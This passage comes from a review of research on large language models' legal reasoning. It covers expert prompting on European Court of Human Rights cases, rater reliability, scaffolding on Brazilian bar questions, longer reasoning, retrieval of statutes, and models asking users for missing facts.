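| Conciseness, students | 3.87 | 4.38 | 4.10 |
| Conciseness, model judges | 3.83 | 4.49 | 3.92 |
| Correct predictions | 82% | 77% | 77% |

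GPT-5.4 had clearly learned the four-step test already, since it covered 96% of the steps without instructions. It most often left out the lawfulness step, which was missing from about 10% of the plain answers according to the students and 18% according to the judges.

Comprehensiveness rose partly because fewer steps were missing, which score 0, and partly because steps were treated more fully. If we count only the steps that were present, the students' average for the plain prompt is 3.95 ÷ 0.96, or about 4.1, so roughly a third of the half-point gain came from including missing steps. By the judges' ratings, that share is about 60%.

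The expert's steps also made the answers 28% shorter on average, and ratings for both comprehensiveness and conciseness rose. By contrast, in the rubric training described earlier, a model became more complete by writing longer and worse answers.

Part of the gain could come from easier grading. The expert prompt produced four paragraphs under the headings the raters were looking for, whereas the plain answers often spread one step over several paragraphs or combined two steps in one. Nobody rated the clarity of these answers, so we can't calculate the gap between their clarity and completeness.

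We can learn little from the predictions. The Court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a program that always predicted one would have matched the accuracy of both sets of instructions. The plain prompt did better by a single case. The expert prompt, as printed, also contains a mistake. Its last step is to predict a violation if the interference *can* be defended as necessary, which is backward. GPT-5.4 apparently didn't follow this step, because doing so would probably have made most of its predictions wrong. Still, the study isn't a clean test of whether correct expert instructions improve accuracy.

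### A prisoner's printouts

One of the cases shows that an answer can include every step and still miss the argument that decided the outcome. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tergek v. Türkiye* (2025) concerned a man in a Turkish prison for membership of an armed terrorist organization. In 2018 his wife sent him 61 pages printed from the internet. He said they contained exercises for his injured ankle and material for a course in real-estate management. The prison withheld them under a general policy on internet printouts, and its decision didn't address their contents.

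The Court found no violation, largely because checking large numbers of printouts would overburden prison staff, as Ní Chinnéide (2025) explains in *Procedural and substantive deference*. The Court also noted that published books, unlike printouts, have usually gone through some review before they reach a prison, and that printouts could contain hidden messages from outside.

GPT-5.4 predicted a violation with all three prompts. Each answer discusses necessity at length and makes much the same argument, that the prison should have examined these particular pages instead of excluding a whole category. None mentions the burden on staff. The answers to the plain and expert prompts each scored 2 out of 5 for this step.

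Raina and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the Court's tacit understanding that prisons need a workable system, but the prompt contained that argument. Paragraph 23 of the facts summarizes an earlier ruling by Türkiye's Constitutional Court, which held that inspecting photocopies in the same way as books would unreasonably burden prisons and courts. The answer to the expert prompt criticizes the Constitutional Court for a "formulaic reference to its earlier case-law" but does not explain what that case law was.

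This omission matters to a lawyer preparing Tergek's case. After reading paragraph 23, the lawyer might still expect to win, but would know to prepare a reply to the workload argument.

Simply counting references would barely reveal the problem. The Court's reasoning cites four of the numbered paragraphs that GPT-5.4 had received. All three answers cite three of those four (75%), but omit the one with the winning argument. Across all the cases, the answers cited 81% to 86% of the available paragraphs that the Court had relied on. They also cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13.

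The Court dealt with the lawfulness step in two sentences because neither side disputed that the prison had acted under Turkish law. The plain answer reached the same conclusion in one sentence and got a low score for being so brief and for combining lawfulness with legitimate aims. The answer to the expert prompt spent a paragraph on lawfulness, concluded only that the facts "strongly" supported a finding of unlawfulness, and moved on to the next step. The researchers fairly criticize that conclusion as vague, but GPT-5.4 couldn't have known that the parties agreed on the point.

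The prediction was reasonable, because the judges split four to three. The dissenting judges argued that the refusal was neither necessary nor proportionate, according to Turkish Minute's *ECtHR finds no rights violation in Turkish prisoner's denied access*. Völkerrechtsblog's *Blanket Bans behind Bars* (2025) calls the judgment a "troubling departure" from the Court's earlier decisions. GPT-5.4's answers present the losing side's case but leave out the best argument for the other side, so they would have been incomplete even if Tergek had won.

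### Whether the reasoning was shallow

Raina and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4's analyses are "structurally complete but substantively shallow," but their ratings don't clearly support the claim of shallowness. They describe the comprehensiveness scores as between 3 and 4, yet four of the six averages in their table are 4 or higher, and the students gave the answers to the expert prompt 4.45 out of 5.

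The verdict therefore rests mostly on the researchers' close reading of the answers, and they print only two cases in full. They report that vague conclusions, reliance on national courts' findings and thin analysis of proportionality recur across the collection. The students may still have rated the answers fairly, since an answer might cover most of what the Court said about a step but miss the consideration that settled it, as with the printouts. Or the students may have been too generous to well-written paragraphs. Model judges were slightly stricter than the students on comprehensiveness, although an earlier abstract of *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* described the human ratings as stricter.

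The students' ratings contain little information about individual answers. Their comprehensiveness scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. The researchers reasonably attribute the low alpha to nearly all the ratings being high, but this also means we can't use the ratings to tell a fuller answer from a thinner one.

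The comparison between prompts is more trustworthy because each average combines 240 ratings, from 20 cases, four steps and three students. All three students ranked the expert's steps first, the guide second and the plain prompt third. If each had ranked the prompts at random, the chance of all three agreeing on an order would have been 1 in 36. The three model judges also ranked them in this order.

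The judges' scores for comprehensiveness correlated only weakly with the students' average, from 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. The judges agreed with each other much better, with an alpha of 0.41. Raina and colleagues conclude that model judges are consistent but can't replace people.

However, no judge could have matched such noisy ratings closely. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's scores, then averaging three students gives a reliability of:

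> (3 × 0.09) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

Even a perfect judge's scores would typically correlate with that average at only √0.23, or about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is not so far below this. This rough calculation suggests that the weak match is due as much to the students' ratings as to the judges.

The study found no sign that more comprehensive answers predict outcomes better, but because of noise it could easily have missed a moderate connection. Over 60 answers, the correlation between comprehensiveness and prediction accuracy was 0.08. Answers with correct predictions averaged 4.27 for comprehensiveness, and those with wrong predictions averaged 4.20. If the true correlation were 0.3, noise of this size would reduce it to about 0.14, which 60 answers are too few to distinguish from zero.

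GPT-5.4's training data may also have included some of the judgments, since it runs to August 31, 2025, and about half of the cases appeared before then. The model evidently didn't recall the outcome of Tergek's case, which was one of the earlier ones.

### Steps with and without their content

Expert instructions can name a step, such as "state the relevant rule," or supply the rule itself. In *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, Calais, Santos and colleagues tested the two kinds separately on 3,123 multiple-choice questions from the Brazilian bar examination. They started with explanations by law professors and had a model divide each one into facts, issue, rules, application and conclusion.

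Seventeen models answered the questions first with no structure, then with these five headings to fill in themselves. The researchers then filled in the headings one at a time from the professors' explanations, with an extra stage that gave only the name of the relevant law before its content. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | No headings | Blank headings | Facts, issue and name of the law | Rule added | Application added | Conclusion added |
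|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 85 | 87 | 89 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning | 78 | 73 | 74 | 95 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61 | 61 | 67 | 88 | 97 | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63 | 61 | 64 | 80 | 88 | 90 |
| Jurema 7B | 67 | 59 | 59 | 70 | 87 | 84 |

Blank headings lowered the accuracy of ten of the 17 models and raised it for only two. Naming the law didn't help much either. The large gains came from giving the models the content of the rule, which suggests that many of them didn't know the rule, rather than just needing a reminder to apply it. But the rule, like the statutes supplied in the Korean study, also pointed to the issue that mattered.

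This is compatible with the results for GPT-5.4. Headings can improve coverage by making a model address a step it would otherwise skip, but they don't supply knowledge the model lacks, so the answer may be no more correct. The Brazilian test was multiple choice, so it measured only correctness.

More guidance sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. Calais and colleagues call an answer stable if the model gets the question right at every stage from the blank headings onward. For mid-sized models, stable accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower than ordinary accuracy. The gap was much smaller for the strongest versions of GPT-5.2.

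The measure is strict because a model has to be right seven times in a row. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right at each stage would be stable on only 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or about 70%, of the questions. The researchers ran each stage three times and took a majority vote to check whether the reversals were random. This reduced the reversals slightly, but most of the instability remained.

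Jurema 7B, a small model with extra training in Brazilian law, was particularly unstable. For example, when the researchers gave it a reference to the correct article of the consumer code but not the text, it wrote that an advertisement can't be abusive if its audience easily recognizes it as advertising. The code actually treats advertising as abusive if it exploits children's lack of judgment. The reference apparently led Jurema to invent a rule.

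It isn't settled whether people or models should write the steps. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models*, steps designed by people raised one legal model's coverage of the expected elements from 46% to 53%, but models generally reasoned better with steps they had written themselves. GPT-5.4, by contrast, did better with the expert's steps than with its own, which it had drawn from the Court's guide, though it wrote them once for all Article 10 cases rather than separately for each case.

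### Longer reasoning

Reasoning longer before answering gives a model more opportunity to find a missing point. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025), by the team that counted the factors in trade secret arguments, examined whether this helps. The models had to identify how a current case differs from a precedent in ways that could justify a different outcome.

Suppose a company won a trade secret case partly because its employees had signed confidentiality agreements, and a second company without such agreements now relies on that case as precedent. The second company's opponent can emphasize the difference, because it suggests that the company didn't protect its secret. But if the second company kept the secret locked away, it can downplay the difference by pointing to that precaution. The researchers call a difference significant if one side can emphasize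 it and the other can't downplay it.

The models had to solve three tasks, with 253 examples of each:

- list every relevant difference between the two cases
- decide whether a given difference can be emphasized and whether it can be downplayed
- list all the significant differences

They received structured facts and a diagram of how each fact supports broader legal points. A program calculated the correct answers.

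Every model got the first task completely right. On the second, GPT-5 led with 92%. The version of Qwen3 235B that reasons before answering scored 79%, compared with 30% for the version that doesn't. On the third, the reasoning version scored 34%, higher than any other model, and the non-reasoning version scored 0%.

The third task gives credit only for a list with nothing missing and nothing extra, so it tests coverage and correctness together. The comparison is good evidence that reasoning helps with both. But the two versions differ in more than the length of their reasoning, so some of the benefit may come from how the developers trained them.

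On the second task, GPT-5 reasoned for longer when it was wrong (4,456 tokens on average) than when it was right (3,081). Zhang and colleagues suggest that models can get stuck in unproductive loops. But harder examples probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. To find out whether extra reasoning causes errors, researchers would have to vary its length on the same examples.

The GPT-5.4 study fits this pattern. The model generated an average of 3,550 tokens of hidden reasoning when given the steps from the Court's guide, and 2,016 when given the expert's steps. Its answers were still less comprehensive with the guide's steps, so telling the model what to consider apparently helped more than additional reasoning did.

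### Supplying the law

In retrieval, a search program finds statutes, rulings or other documents and adds them to the prompt. Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2023) reported an early success with retrieval in *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)*. They asked GPT-4 to explain how courts had interpreted 42 phrases from federal statutes, such as "navigation equipment." GPT-4 wrote a short and a long explanation of each phrase, both with and without sentences from relevant court decisions in the prompt.

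Two legal scholars on the research team compared explanations that GPT-4 wrote with and without the court decisions. Those written without them looked excellent at first, but some cited cases that the scholars couldn't find, and others attributed invented content to real cases. The scholars found no inventions in the explanations written with the decisions. They also tended to prefer these explanations for "information richness," which included how comprehensive they were. The gap between the two versions was smallest on clarity, as we would expect if GPT-4 could already write clearly but needed help with the substance.

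This was the best case for retrieval, because people had already identified the most useful sentences. The remaining faults came from those sentences. One explanation relied on a dissenting opinion, and another on a case that a court had since overturned.

Later studies show that retrieval can restore legal text that models leave out. In one test in *Legal-R1* (2026), a Chinese legal model had to reproduce the text of statutes. Adding retrieval and a program that ranks the results raised its score on 364 of 500 questions. Without retrieval, the model reproduced an older version of an article on consumer rights, which lacked the clause protecting personal information. An expert reading that answer might not notice the omission without looking up the current law.

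Choi and colleagues found that supplying the law also improved citations in answers to the Japanese bar examination. When they added relevant statutes to the prompt with sample answers, Claude 3 Opus's false references to statutes and precedents fell by about two-thirds, to 18, and its genuine references rose by more than a third, to 338. Its average score rose by nearly seven points, to 37.1 out of 100, but GPT-4o and o3 each gained only about one point. Across the three models, the share of expert comments that mentioned missing or incorrect statutes fell from 34% to 17%. Complaints about poor application of the law to the facts remained common, at 28%.

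The newest and most detailed test supports the same conclusion. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) collects 81 practice cases for Germany's state examination in law, each requiring a complete legal opinion. The reference solutions average about 7,000 words and cite 52 provisions, although the facts mention only about four. The researchers tested seven models with eight retrieval setups and used three other models to grade the opinions.

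The best setup raised scores by at most 4.1 points out of 100, and three of the models didn't improve significantly with any setup. Poor searching is part of the reason. Even when the program could return 50 results, it found less than a quarter of the provisions cited in the reference solution. But when the researchers supplied about 91% of those provisions directly, scores rose by only two to six points.

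A model with nearly all the right statutes can still write a much weaker opinion than the reference. A statute gives a rule, but often doesn't explain what issues the rule raises, how courts interpret it or how it applies to the facts. Zubaer and colleagues cite earlier German research in which short examination guidelines helped more than full legal texts. Similarly, in the GPT-5.4 study, four short steps from an expert worked better than steps drawn from a long official guide.

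Across 32 models tested without retrieval, opinion scores correlated at 0.92 with the ability to recite statutes from memory. Stronger models are probably better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that memorizing statutes would improve a model's opinions. Supplying the statutes had only a small effect, which suggests that knowing their text isn't enough.

Results from other countries also show that answers can often be wrong even after a successful search. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), answers about Canadian case law were only 58% to 63% accurate even when the models received the right documents. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that better retrieval substantially improved answers about fire-safety rules, but models given only some of the relevant rules often gave unsupported answers instead of declining to answer. A user who sees real statutes quoted in such an answer may wrongly assume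 that nothing is missing.

### Asking for missing facts

Some facts, such as what a tenant agreed to orally, can only come from the user, so the model has to ask for them. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 432 Chinese civil judgments to test whether models ask for such facts and whether asking helps them predict the outcome.

In a preliminary experiment, eight law students and eight students without legal training read about a real case for two minutes, then described it from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 87% of the key details and the others 68%, in descriptions of similar length. People without legal training often don't know which facts matter, so they leave some of them out of their questions.

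The researchers then gave three models descriptions that lacked essential facts. The models explicitly told the user what was missing only 4% to 7% of the time. In 34% to 41% of cases, they simply predicted the verdict, which leaves the answer incomplete even if it states the law well.

For the main test, the team wrote two versions of each consultation, one complete and one without the facts at the center of the dispute. Ten models predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. They worked from the incomplete version alone, from the incomplete version plus up to three rounds of questions to another model playing the client, and from the complete version. The scores measure agreement with the real verdicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" lowers the score the most.

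| Model | No questions | Model may ask | Asks for the missing facts | Asks about something else | Complete facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Eight of the ten models did better when they were allowed to ask questions. For the three in the table, asking questions closed between a quarter and two-fifths of the gap between predictions made with incomplete facts and those made with complete facts. This rose to a little over half when the researchers used dialogues in which the model's questions brought out the missing facts. Dialogues that didn't bring out those facts led to worse predictions than asking no questions.

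The benefit therefore depends on asking the right questions. Claude Opus 5 was the best at this, but in 26% of consultations it came up with no relevant, answerable question within two rounds, even when the researchers required it to ask. Models did best when the missing facts were about who was liable or who held a right, and worst when they were about how much money was owed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that amounts are harder because the relevant figures are scattered across the case.

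The study graded whether the models' predictions were correct, but not how complete their explanations were. The simulated client was also fully cooperative, while real clients may misunderstand a question or avoid an awkward one. The prompt encouraged models to ask too often rather than too rarely, so some asked unnecessary questions when they already had enough information.
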